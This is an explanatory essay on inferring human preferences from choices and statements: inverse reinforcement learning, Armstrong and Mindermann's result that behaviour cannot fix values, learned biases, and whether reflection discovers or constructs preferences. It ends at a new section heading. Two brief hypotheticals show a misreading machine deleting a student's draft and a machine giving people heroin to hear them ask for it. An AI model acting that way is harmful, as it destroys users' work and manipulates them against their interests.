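# Inferring human preferences when the answer depends on reflection and updateless reasoning

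## Preferences, behaviour and the problem of inference

Preference inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what they do and say. Economists do it to predict how people will respond to a new tax, and computer scientists do it to give a machine a goal that nobody has managed to write down. Both face the problem that people do things they wish they did not do, and that what people say they want can change once they have thought about it.

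A woman buys a packet of cigarettes most evenings and says, most mornings, that she wishes she didn't. Many smokers are like her. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, estimated from a national survey that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, and that 53.3% had made an attempt. Fewer than one in ten succeed in a given year, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. The woman's purchases and her words suggest different things about what she wants, and a friend, doctor or shopping app trying to help her would have to decide what to go by.

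### Preference, utility and policy

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006), Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff treat a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that somebody holds it and it compares one thing with another. "I would rather be a non-smoker than a smoker" therefore expresses a preference, but "Smoking is bad" does not. For the purpose of inference, a preference is a ranking of possible outcomes used to guide choice. Theorists usually require the ranking to be complete, so that any two outcomes can be compared, and transitive, so that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real people's preferences may violate both requirements. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff mention someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

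A utility function represents preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If only the ranking matters, any numbers in the right order will do. When outcomes are uncertain, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too. Suppose the smoker ranks three outcomes, from best to worst: living contentedly without cigarettes, smoking as she does now, and quitting in misery only to start again. The numbers 100, 60 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 100, 5 and 0. Now she considers an attempt to quit that has a one in ten chance of success. Its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. That is below 60 but above 5, so she should keep smoking on the first set of numbers and try to quit on the second. With the first set, she can therefore sincerely rank living without cigarettes highest and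 still make no mistake by buying them every night. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to recover utilities that capture these relative gaps from a person's choices among lotteries.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible situation, such as "buy a packet on the way home unless there is a queue". It may also give probabilities, such as buying on nine evenings out of ten. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists more often use the word for a government's taxes and regulations. An observer sees a sample of the acts that a person's policy produces, and getting from the policy to the preference behind it takes a further inference.

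### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". His approach became revealed preference theory. If someone takes X when she could have had Y, then X is at least as good as Y for her. The main test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she chooses X when Y is available, there must be no other set of options containing both from which she chooses Y and leaves X. The smoker who buys a packet every evening, when she could have bought a cinema ticket instead, passes this test. On Samuelson's definition she prefers to smoke, whatever she regrets or wishes, because there is no hidden preference behind her choices.

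Inferring a ranking from choices is difficult even when the person regrets none of them. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff describe a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea instead of going home, but who leaves in a hurry on the next visit, when the friend offers tea or cocaine. His choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but they are sensible, because the new offer told him something about his host. Keeping the axiom requires redescribing the options so that tea with a cocaine user is a different outcome from tea, and the record of choices doesn't show how to do this.

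Few economists fully accepted Samuelson's view. Some still treat preferences as mere summaries of choice patterns, while mentalists, such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman, hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. This disagreement affects how to treat what the smoker says. Her words may be another piece of behaviour, like her purchases, or a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. Her case could also fit what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a preference about preferences, since an addict may prefer not to prefer smoking. By contrast, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in information, prices and income, could explain addiction. All of these views are compatible with the same record of purchases.

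### Working backwards from actions

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward function assigns a number to each step it takes. In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody has comparable numbers for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from actions to the goal they serve. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer describes the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her and what each action leads to. The observer then works out how somebody with each of various candidate reward functions would behave, and keeps the candidates whose predicted behaviour is closest to the record. Economists had been doing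 much the same since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived at closely related mathematics.

Everything hangs on the middle step, from reward to behaviour. Perfect optimality is too strict, since one odd evening would refute it. Most researchers therefore allow for noise, and the standard formula is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

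where the value of an action is the utility to be expected from it, later consequences included. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give its usual name, Boltzmann rationality, and explain the parameter β: at zero the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity she always takes the best option.

Suppose buying a packet has value 1 for the smoker and walking past the shop has value 0. With β = 1, the two exponentials are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so she buys with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 0.73. With β = 3 the probability is about 0.95, and with β = 0 it is 0.5. Only the difference between the values matters, so values of 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities.

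An observer can work backwards from her choices to her preferences. If she buys on nine evenings out of ten, the odds are nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so β times the gap must be about 2.2. The gap in favour of buying is therefore 2.2 if β is 1 and 0.55 if β is 4. The observer cannot determine β from the purchases alone, but any positive β implies that she prefers smoking. The formula treats the tenth evening as noise and has no term for the mornings.

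The choice of β does matter when there is little evidence. Suppose the observer starts out undecided between two hypotheses, that buying is better for her by 1 and that it is worse by 1, and then sees a single purchase. The probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.73 with β = 1 and to 0.993 with β = 5, so with the higher β a single lapse leaves the observer almost certain that buying is better for her. Similarly, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful to inference. It also reports, in the formula's favour, that a noisy model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases. But in the smoker's case, the formula ranks what she does more often above what she does less often for every positive β.

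It is also unclear what the noise represents. Economists in the discrete choice tradition assume that the person always picks her best option and that the observer doesn't see part of her situation. Perhaps she had a sore throat on the tenth evening. The same formula also fits the interpretation that her choice that evening was a mistake, which the economists' assumption rules out.

The formula can also be applied to what she says. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human feedback as noisy choices of this form, so "I wish I didn't smoke" becomes a choice from among the things she might have said. This puts her speech and her purchases on one scale, but the two still conflict, and the observer has to decide how far to trust each.

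Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the example of a daily smoker who wants to quit to argue that a model may predict a person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what that person values. They propose including the suspected bias in the model. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome delayed by d days counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Suppose a packet of cigarettes is worth 6 to the smoker immediately, and an evening without it is worth 10, enjoyed the next day. At the shop counter she compares 6 with 10/2 = 5 and buys the packet. Three days earlier she would have compared 6/4 = 1.5 with 10/5 = 2 and sincerely resolved to abstain.

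They gave their program a comparable case, in which somebody passes tempting doughnut shops on the way to a vegetarian café and eats doughnuts on two occasions out of three. A model without temptation implies that this person prefers doughnuts. Their model, which includes temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. So inference can, in principle, favour the option chosen less often. But 0.59 is a modest probability, and it depends on their having included temptation among the possible explanations.

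### How much the observer needs to know

For many purposes, these problems don't matter. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%, and the researchers didn't need to ask whether the travellers should have chosen those destinations. Abbeel and Ng made the point theoretically in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their algorithm comes close to an expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Success at a bounded task is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a person's preferences.

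In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two kinds of value learning. A narrow learner infers the subgoals a person is pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious learner infers preferences over very long-term outcomes, so that if humanity disappeared tomorrow, the learner could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. For the smoker, a narrow assistant finds a shop that is still open, or reminds her about the nicotine patches she asked for. A system able to rearrange her life over decades has to know whether, by her own standards, a life with cigarettes is better than one without.

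Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defines the task as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that an AI system could then maximise. Shah's purpose is to define the behaviour people would want from the system, so he allows unlimited computing power and data, even data from placing a person in simulated worlds with false memories and watching what she does. Imitation would not be enough, because at best it matches human performance, and a perfect imitator of the smoker would still buy cigarettes on nine evenings out of ten.

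Christiano thinks the narrow approach goes further than it first appears to, and he doubts that there is a unified "what I want" in many of the hard cases. He also concedes that a sufficiently clever machine will make plans no human would have thought of, and that correcting the mistakes a person would recognise does not show which of those plans are good. Much of the field has gone ahead without settling the matter. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, and found that most never define values and rely on preferences as a stand-in. They built their sample outwards from four papers on training with human feedback, so it leans towards the tradition most likely to substitute preferences for values.

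Anyone who wants the ambitious kind of answer faces three questions. The first is whether behaviour fixes a preference. A contented smoker and a tempted one can make the same purchases, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favouring simpler explanations does not settle such cases. The second is whether reflection fixes a preference if behaviour doesn't. The philosopher Richard Arneson described a person's ideally considered preferences as those she would have after thorough deliberation, if she were calm, fully informed and made no errors in reasoning, but Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff see no easy way to determine what those would be. The third is what to do if different reflections disagree. The smoker might reach different conclusions depending on whether she spends an afternoon on a cancer ward before or after hearing a good argument for living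 as one pleases. In the discussion under his post, Shah accepts that the arguments people happen to hear can change even their considered goals.

One proposal for handling such disagreement comes from decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a policy from the standpoint it held before making an observation, instead of choosing an act afterwards. Applied to reflection, this means choosing a single policy for all the courses a person's thinking might take, before learning which one it took.

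## Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants

Someone who has watched the smoker for a month could not learn what she really wants just by watching for another ten years. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that what a person wants remains open even when the observer knows her whole policy and can predict what she would do in every situation, including situations that never arise.

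### Planners and rewards

Between wanting something and doing something, a person has to work out what to do, and she may do it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann represent this step by a planner, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The person's skill goes into the planner, along with her forgetfulness, her false beliefs and her weakness for cigarettes. If R is her reward function, p her planner and π her policy, then

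p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and has to infer the reward function R without knowing the planner that turns R into π. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to name one of them. Any reward function is consistent with π, because a planner can be any function from rewards to policies, including one that returns π whatever the reward is.

Suppose the smoker's policy is to buy a packet on the way home unless there is a queue. Here are three pairs that explain it.

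| Pair | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 for buying when there is no queue and for walking past when there is one; 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Minimiser | −1 for buying when there is no queue and for walking past when there is one; 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Automaton | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and buys unless there is a queue |

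All of these predict her behaviour perfectly, but they have very different implications for anyone who wants to help her. If she is a maximiser, she needs no help. If she is a minimiser, she does the worst possible thing every evening, and a friend should steer her past the empty shop and into the queue. If she is an automaton, nothing anyone does will matter to her.

The policy also fits the tempted smoker. At the counter, she values a packet at 6 and an evening without one at a discounted 5, so she buys it. If having to queue lowers the packet's value by 2, to 4, she walks past. Her friends would probably favour this explanation, which implies that they should keep her away from the shop altogether.

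Some ambiguity in preference inference is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the behaviour nor the ranking. Other ambiguity comes from seeing too few situations, and an observer can resolve it by looking at more, if the person always acts optimally. Rawat and Rust show how large this second kind of ambiguity can be by counting the unknowns for a person with |S| possible situations and |A| possible actions. Observing her policy gives |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, while her rewards, her beliefs about what leads to what and her discounting of the future contain 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns in total. With two situations and two actions, 2 known numbers must determine 11 unknowns. Economists usually resolve this by assuming that rewards and beliefs follow formulas with only a few unknowns, or that people's beliefs match the real odds. The ambiguity between the maximiser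 and the minimiser is worse, because observing more situations cannot tell them apart.

Acting on the wrong pair can lose a great deal of value. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this loss by regret, the difference between the best achievable value and the value actually achieved. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for every policy a machine might follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. To see where the half comes from, suppose one action is worth 1 and another −1, and the machine has no clue which is which. If it commits to one action, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, it expects 0 where it could have had 1, so its expected regret is 1, and no other policy can guarantee less.

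### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists always have more hypotheses than their data can exclude, so they prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not rule out the minimiser, even though the minimiser looks contrived.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy is a million bits long, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward" takes another hundred. Then any pair that fits her must be at least 999,900 bits long, because a shorter pair plus the instruction would give a program for her policy of less than a million bits. The automaton consists of the million-bit program and the instruction "ignore the reward and do this", which adds perhaps a hundred bits. That puts it within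 two hundred bits of the shortest possible pair. The maximiser and the minimiser can be built in a similar way, so all three are close to the minimum length, however complicated the smoker is.

We cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we take whichever pair of planner and reward function seems most reasonable, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts planning. The behaviour stays the same, and the two minus signs add almost no complexity.

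Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger claim, which they call a conjecture: the reasonable pair is much more complex than the silly ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the silly ones. One consideration in its favour is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and it shifted more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's planner has to include the size of every such effect. Another consideration is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Subjects in a study by Slovic and Tversky disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A verdict on which of the smoker's acts are mistakes therefore contains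 information about who gave it and what they had just been discussing, which her policy doesn't contain.

The reversal of signs does not depend on any claim about what is reasonable, so it still holds if the conjecture is rejected. A method that cannot tell whether someone wants cigarettes or loathes them is no use to a helper, whether or not it also favours explanations that treat people as automata.

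### How far the result reaches

Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their theorem is false in some languages. For example, someone could design a language in which the right pair for the smoker is written "0" and every other pair takes a billion characters, but they would need to know the right pair already. The proof requires only that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers, have short programs, as they do in ordinary languages.

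Other measures of simplicity don't identify what someone wants either. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the automaton, since it runs as fast as the policy it copies. Some people have proposed that the planner and reward should be about equally complex. That would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not a hybrid that treats the smoker as an automaton on weekdays and a maximiser at weekends.

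A more interesting objection is that the same argument applies to physics. The laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together produce its history, and we could divide the explanation between them in absurd ways too. Nobody gives up physics because of this. But physicists mostly want predictions, which are the same for every division that fits, whereas the smoker's friend wants to know the reward function itself. The objection would be stronger if the smoker's brain stored something like a reward function and ran a planner on it, because the shortest program for her behaviour might then contain the two as separate parts. Whether brains are built like that is an empirical question, and observing behaviour doesn't settle it.

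Looking at how someone reaches a decision may help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and he can beat her only with one unlikely pair of tens, though he has been betting very confidently. She calls. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it exceeds one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases, but the procedure behind it shows her motive. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" in her procedure really is her estimate of that chance, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong in a comment thread whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not unless one also had a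 rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model.

People judge each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Hardly anyone who heard the smoker's morning regrets would take her for a minimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they determine which behaviour counts as a mistake. "What a person calmly regrets was probably an error" would be one, and "people are roughly competent at getting what they want" another. They connect this with Hume's point that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be without a premise about what ought to be. They leave open which normative assumptions to make and whether a few would be enough.

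### Assuming a particular bias

The most direct approach is to write the suspected bias into the model of how a person plans. Evans and colleagues did this in the program that inferred a modest preference for the vegetarian café over the more frequently visited doughnut shops. They describe a person by what she believes, what she values, how noisily she chooses, how steeply she discounts delay, and whether she foresees her own lapses. A naive person expects to weigh things later as she does now, so she takes the short route to the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes a longer route. The detour is informative because someone who simply liked doughnuts would have gone straight to the nearest shop. The program computes how probable each combination of these traits is, given the route.

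The walkers were invented and had no true preferences to check against, so Evans and colleagues compared the program with people. They asked 120 subjects, who had already seen the walker choose the café on other days, to rate explanations for the two routes. Yielding to temptation and avoiding it got the highest ratings. Subjects who wrote their own explanations without that background more often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a shop was closed, or a plain preference for one shop. The program ranked the same explanations in its top three. In the case with two visits to the doughnut shops and one to the café, 54% of 50 subjects inferred a preference for the café, close to the program's 0.59. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so an even split is also possible.

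Agreement of this kind shows that the program has captured some of the normative assumptions people share, but not that those assumptions are true. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

A bias may even make inference easier once the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone walking near a hole with two prizes beyond it. A rational walker avoids the hole whichever prize is bigger, which reveals nothing about the prizes, but an over-optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the prize she prefers.

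A machine that assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong preferences from someone's behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. A machine that assumed she was giving too much weight to immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

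### Learning the bias from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and inferred the rewards along with it. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or subject to temptation in either the naive or the sophisticated way. Every type also had a version with random noise. To test the method, they inferred the rewards from a simulated person's behaviour, planned perfectly for those inferred rewards, and measured what share of the true available reward the plan collected.

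Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the network could not succeed without extra assumptions or data. Both versions assumed that a walker plans in the same way across similar grids. One version also received the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples, so that it could learn how the walker plans from those and apply this to the rest. The other received no rewards. It started from a network trained to imitate perfect planning and then adjusted it to fit the walker, which assumes that people are not far from optimal.

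Averaged over all the walkers, the version with known rewards collected 89.5% of the available reward, and the version that started near optimal collected 86.4%. Both learned the bias and did better than versions that assumed the wrong one. Training the network to assume noisy choice for everyone gave 79.7%, and assuming perfect planning gave 67.0%. Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, the same joint training collected 2.6%.

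The results for the walker who planned perfectly are the most instructive. Shah and colleagues also moved the grids' walls, left the rewards in place, and measured how often each method predicted the walker's next step.

| Method | Share of available reward | Steps predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, started near optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
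| Learned planner, neither kind of help | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning formula in place of the network | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The best predictor had learned practically nothing about what the walker wanted, while the worst had learned nearly everything. This is partly because several steps are often equally good, and then even a correct account of the rewards can miss the one the walker took. But the 72.4% came from grids with new walls, so the usual test of a scientific model, success on new cases, did not expose the failure. The network had found a planner and a reward that worked only in combination.

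Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was small compared with the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network. Their figures support this only for walkers without random noise. For a noisy but otherwise unbiased walker, the exact formula collected 8.7% and the learned planner with known rewards collected 91.4%. How much an observer loses by assuming too much depends on how wrong the assumption is, which the experimenter can check in a simulation.

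Neither kind of help is fully available outside a simulation. Nobody knows exactly what a real person wants even on 7,000 occasions, and when a smoker says she wishes she didn't smoke, people can dispute whether her behaviour is close to optimal. Even the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar situations is hard to state. Shah told Filan, who interviewed him about the paper for a podcast, that he could not define it formally, because a rule such as "do this in one room and that in another" is technically a single planner. In practice he relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. He had also come to view the noisy-choice formula more favourably, though he conceded that it probably still treats any systematic mistake as something the person wanted.

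In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who begins badly and improves with practice. They prove that inference succeeds in some settings and that no such guarantee exists in others. Practice helps because early mistakes fade, but confirmation bias may never fade, since it filters the evidence that would correct it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) analyses such a filter and finds that an observer who only watches can fail permanently, with losses growing in proportion to time, while one who intervenes can recover the hidden preference.

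That does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because their observer already knows what the person would do under every possible intervention. Experiments can therefore help only someone who has first said what form the bias takes. *From Observation to Intervention* does this by separating correct reasoning from distortion in its formal description of the user.

### A prior needs a rule for updating it

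In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that an observer who settles for probabilities instead of certainty gains little from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible preferences, and that almost the entire problem lies in how to update it. Updating on evidence requires a claim about how likely that evidence would be if the person had particular preferences, and this is a claim about the planner.

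Suppose the observer is evenly divided on whether the smoker prefers smoking or quitting. The observer also considers two planners. With a reliable planner she does what she prefers nine times out of ten. With a craving planner she buys nine times out of ten whatever she prefers. Let q be the initial probability of the reliable planner. She then buys on nine evenings out of ten for years. The record rules out just one combination, a preference for quitting with a reliable planner, and the probability that she prefers smoking settles at

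1 / (2 − q)

If q was 0.9, the observer ends up 91% sure that she prefers smoking. If q was 0.5, the figure is 67%, and if q was 0.1, it is 53%. Watching her every evening for another decade would not change these numbers. The prior over preferences and the evidence are the same in all three cases, so the different conclusions come entirely from q, a belief about how she makes decisions.

Armstrong calls the missing link a bridging law. His example comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. A common bridging law in this framework is that people know their true reward function and pursue it with some random noise. Under that law, someone who asks for more heroin after a first dose has given good evidence of wanting heroin. "People have an imperfect idea of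 their reward and are biased" would be true, but a machine can't use it in a calculation until someone specifies how they are biased. Armstrong concludes that the observer needs a single joint prior over preferences and policies, and that supplying one amounts to supplying the normative assumptions again.

In the comments, Shah disputed part of this, arguing that a machine which treats learning and acting as one problem would have no reason to rig the evidence by giving people heroin to hear them ask for it. He agreed that a machine with a false account of human choice could still try heroin as a genuine experiment, draw the wrong conclusion and act on it.

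### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect reading of a person's behaviour would miss most of her preferences, because most of the situations that would reveal them never arise. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but nothing he has done shows this. Statistics about other people can predict his taste in music, but they are less useful for predicting his preferences about his personal circumstances, and no use for predicting his preferences about a catastrophe that has never happened.

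His solution is that people value many things as means to others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, and is nevertheless confident that the cousin wants no scorpion either, since scorpions threaten health and nearly everyone values health. He proposes a formula in which the value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

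V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact is the expected value of xᵢ if o happens minus its expected value if o doesn't. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0, and that she thinks vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her. An ordinary utility function would record the 6 but not the reason for it, so we couldn't use it to infer that she would also value some other protection against flu.

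This is a persuasive answer to the value generalisation problem, and it corrects the common idea that human values are a long list of unrelated items. It doesn't address the problem of the minimiser. If one reverses the sign of everything Miriam values for its own sake, the formula reverses the sign of everything else too, and the result is a coherent account in which she wants flu and plans badly. The inference also assumes that her planner correctly connects her aims with the means to them. It works for scorpions because almost every plausible account of a person agrees about them, but the accounts of the smoker disagree about cigarettes.

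de Font-Reaulx leaves a related question open. Somebody may value smoking only because he falsely believes it to be nearly harmless. Should a machine help him get what he wants, or what he would want if he knew better? The formula can calculate either, depending on whether one puts in his probabilities or the true ones.

### Choices against words

Since choices are such an uncertain guide to preferences, one might simply ask people what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) ran an experiment to see which works better when a person delegates decisions to an AI system. Subjects chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions describing how they liked to choose, with their earlier choices still on screen. They then made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that these would be used to test predictions. One copy of the language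 model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from a subject's first 13 choices, and another predicted them from the written instructions. Any of these predictions could determine the subject's bonus. The analysis included 267 of the 296 people who finished, leaving out those who had pasted text into their instructions or written nothing informative.

The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%, a small but statistically significant difference. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the written instructions. But the model was right 65% of the time with no information about the subject, so most of its success came from knowing how people in general choose between lotteries.

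The weakness seems to lie in how subjects write instructions. When the model wrote instructions from a subject's past choices, a fresh copy using them scored 73%, about as well as with the choices themselves. Subjects were also poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and instructions for 28%, but among those for whom it made a difference, only 56% delegated to the more accurate copy, which is not reliably better than chance. Repeating the experiment with GPT-5.4 gave similar results overall. However, when the models received both choices and instructions and the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Someone who gives an assistant both a history and a request is therefore relying on the assistant's built-in normative assumption about which should count more.

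Choices had a larger advantage over written instructions as a basis for prediction among subjects who violated expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational risk-taking. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Both probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so someone who maximizes expected utility should prefer the same prize in both pairs. Each additional reversal of this kind was associated with a fall in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for predictions from written instructions and 2.6 for predictions from choices. A record of choices contains some evidence of the reversals, but subjects may have left them out of their instructions, either because they couldn't describe them or because they wouldn't endorse them on reflection.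 The experiment counts a prediction as correct when it matches the later choice, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Accurate prediction still rules out every pair of planner and reward that implies different behaviour. Where people mostly choose as they would wish to, it is also good evidence of what they want. This is probably true of small lotteries with the odds printed on the screen, but not of the smoker. Judged by predictive accuracy, an assistant that buys her cigarettes beats one that follows the instruction "help me stop". Ellis and Huang acknowledge this difficulty, naming the pull of immediate rewards as one setting in which stated and revealed preferences may differ and a person's true preference may itself be unclear.

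## Forming a preference by reflecting on behaviour and speech

Instead of deciding whether the smoker's purchases or her regrets are better evidence of her preference, an observer can treat both as raw material. Everything she does, says and judges is then proxy data, including her judgements about which of her own acts were mistakes. A process of reflection takes in the data, weighs the conflicting parts against one another and returns a ranking of outcomes, and that ranking is her preference. If D is the proxy data and F the process, then

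preference = F(D)

In the planner equation, p(R) = π, the observer had to infer an unknown reward from behaviour. Here, anyone who has D and F can compute the preference directly, and the hard part is choosing F. One process might give the smoker's morning regrets ten times the weight of her evening purchases, and another might do the reverse. The two could return opposite rankings from the same data. So F contains normative assumptions, as any answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem must. But people can at least inspect F and argue about it, and the smoker's own views on how it should work can be included in D.

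### Discovery or construction

Suppose F concludes that she would rather not smoke. On the discovery reading, she preferred this all along, and F estimated her preference from imperfect evidence. On the construction reading, she had only scattered urges, regrets and principles, and F made a preference out of them, as a court makes law when it decides a case that no statute covers.

People often talk as if they discover their preferences. They say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I hated it", as if they were correcting a mistaken belief. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, take such remarks literally. They propose that people hold beliefs about their own values and revise them as they revise any other belief. On their account, the evidence for these beliefs is reward, meaning the brain's own signals of enjoyment and disgust. For example, someone tries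 escamoles, likes the taste and concludes that they are good. He then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgust and thinks less of them. But he reflects that he would flinch at any insect in his mouth, whatever he valued, so the disgust is poor evidence, and he partly restores his first opinion.

Statisticians call this last step explaining away, and it applies to smoking too. Suppose the relief the smoker feels on lighting up has two independent possible causes, each with a probability of one half: she values smoking, or her body is in nicotine withdrawal. Either is enough to produce the relief, and nothing else does. Feeling relief raises the probability that she values smoking to 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. If she then learns she was in withdrawal, that probability drops back to one half, because withdrawal would have produced the relief anyway.

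Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though they had real values to learn about. They compare values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple doesn't exist, but a viewer can still predict that a spot on it will be there a moment later, and if half the screen turns blue, the viewer blames the screen, not the apple. A commenter replied that without a real apple, nothing determines whether the blue half was a fault or part of the picture, so two people with the same cravings could disagree forever about whether the cravings expressed their values or interfered with them.

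The reply was that some quantities remain slightly uncertain even after all the evidence is in. For example, when people estimate a gas's temperature from the speeds of its particles, any remaining disagreement comes from their priors, but almost any reasonable prior gives nearly the same temperature. In the smoker's case, however, the conclusion depends heavily on whether she starts out by classing cravings as interference. Another commenter entirely rejected the idea of learning about values. He argued that a man who turns away from what he valued as a teenager has changed, as wine changes in the barrel, rather than found out what he valued all along.

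Charlie Steiner defends the construction reading most fully in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts. He argues that people have no "True Values" for a machine to find. Anyone who extracts values from a person has to decide what counts as the person, which surroundings to consider her in, what to do when she says different things at different times, and how to extend her ordinary judgements to strange cases. Steiner sees no privileged way to make these decisions, and different choices can give very different values. A commenter objected that this shows only that True Values are hard to find. Steiner replied that he was mainly criticising the habit of grading a machine by comparing its results with True Values, and that the big question was how to define misalignment without that standard.

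Neither side has a proof, but Armstrong makes a practical argument for construction. Theories on which a unique set of values already exists don't provide an effective method of finding it, so anyone who has to produce an answer will be constructing one anyway.

### What goes wrong when a machine optimises the proxy data

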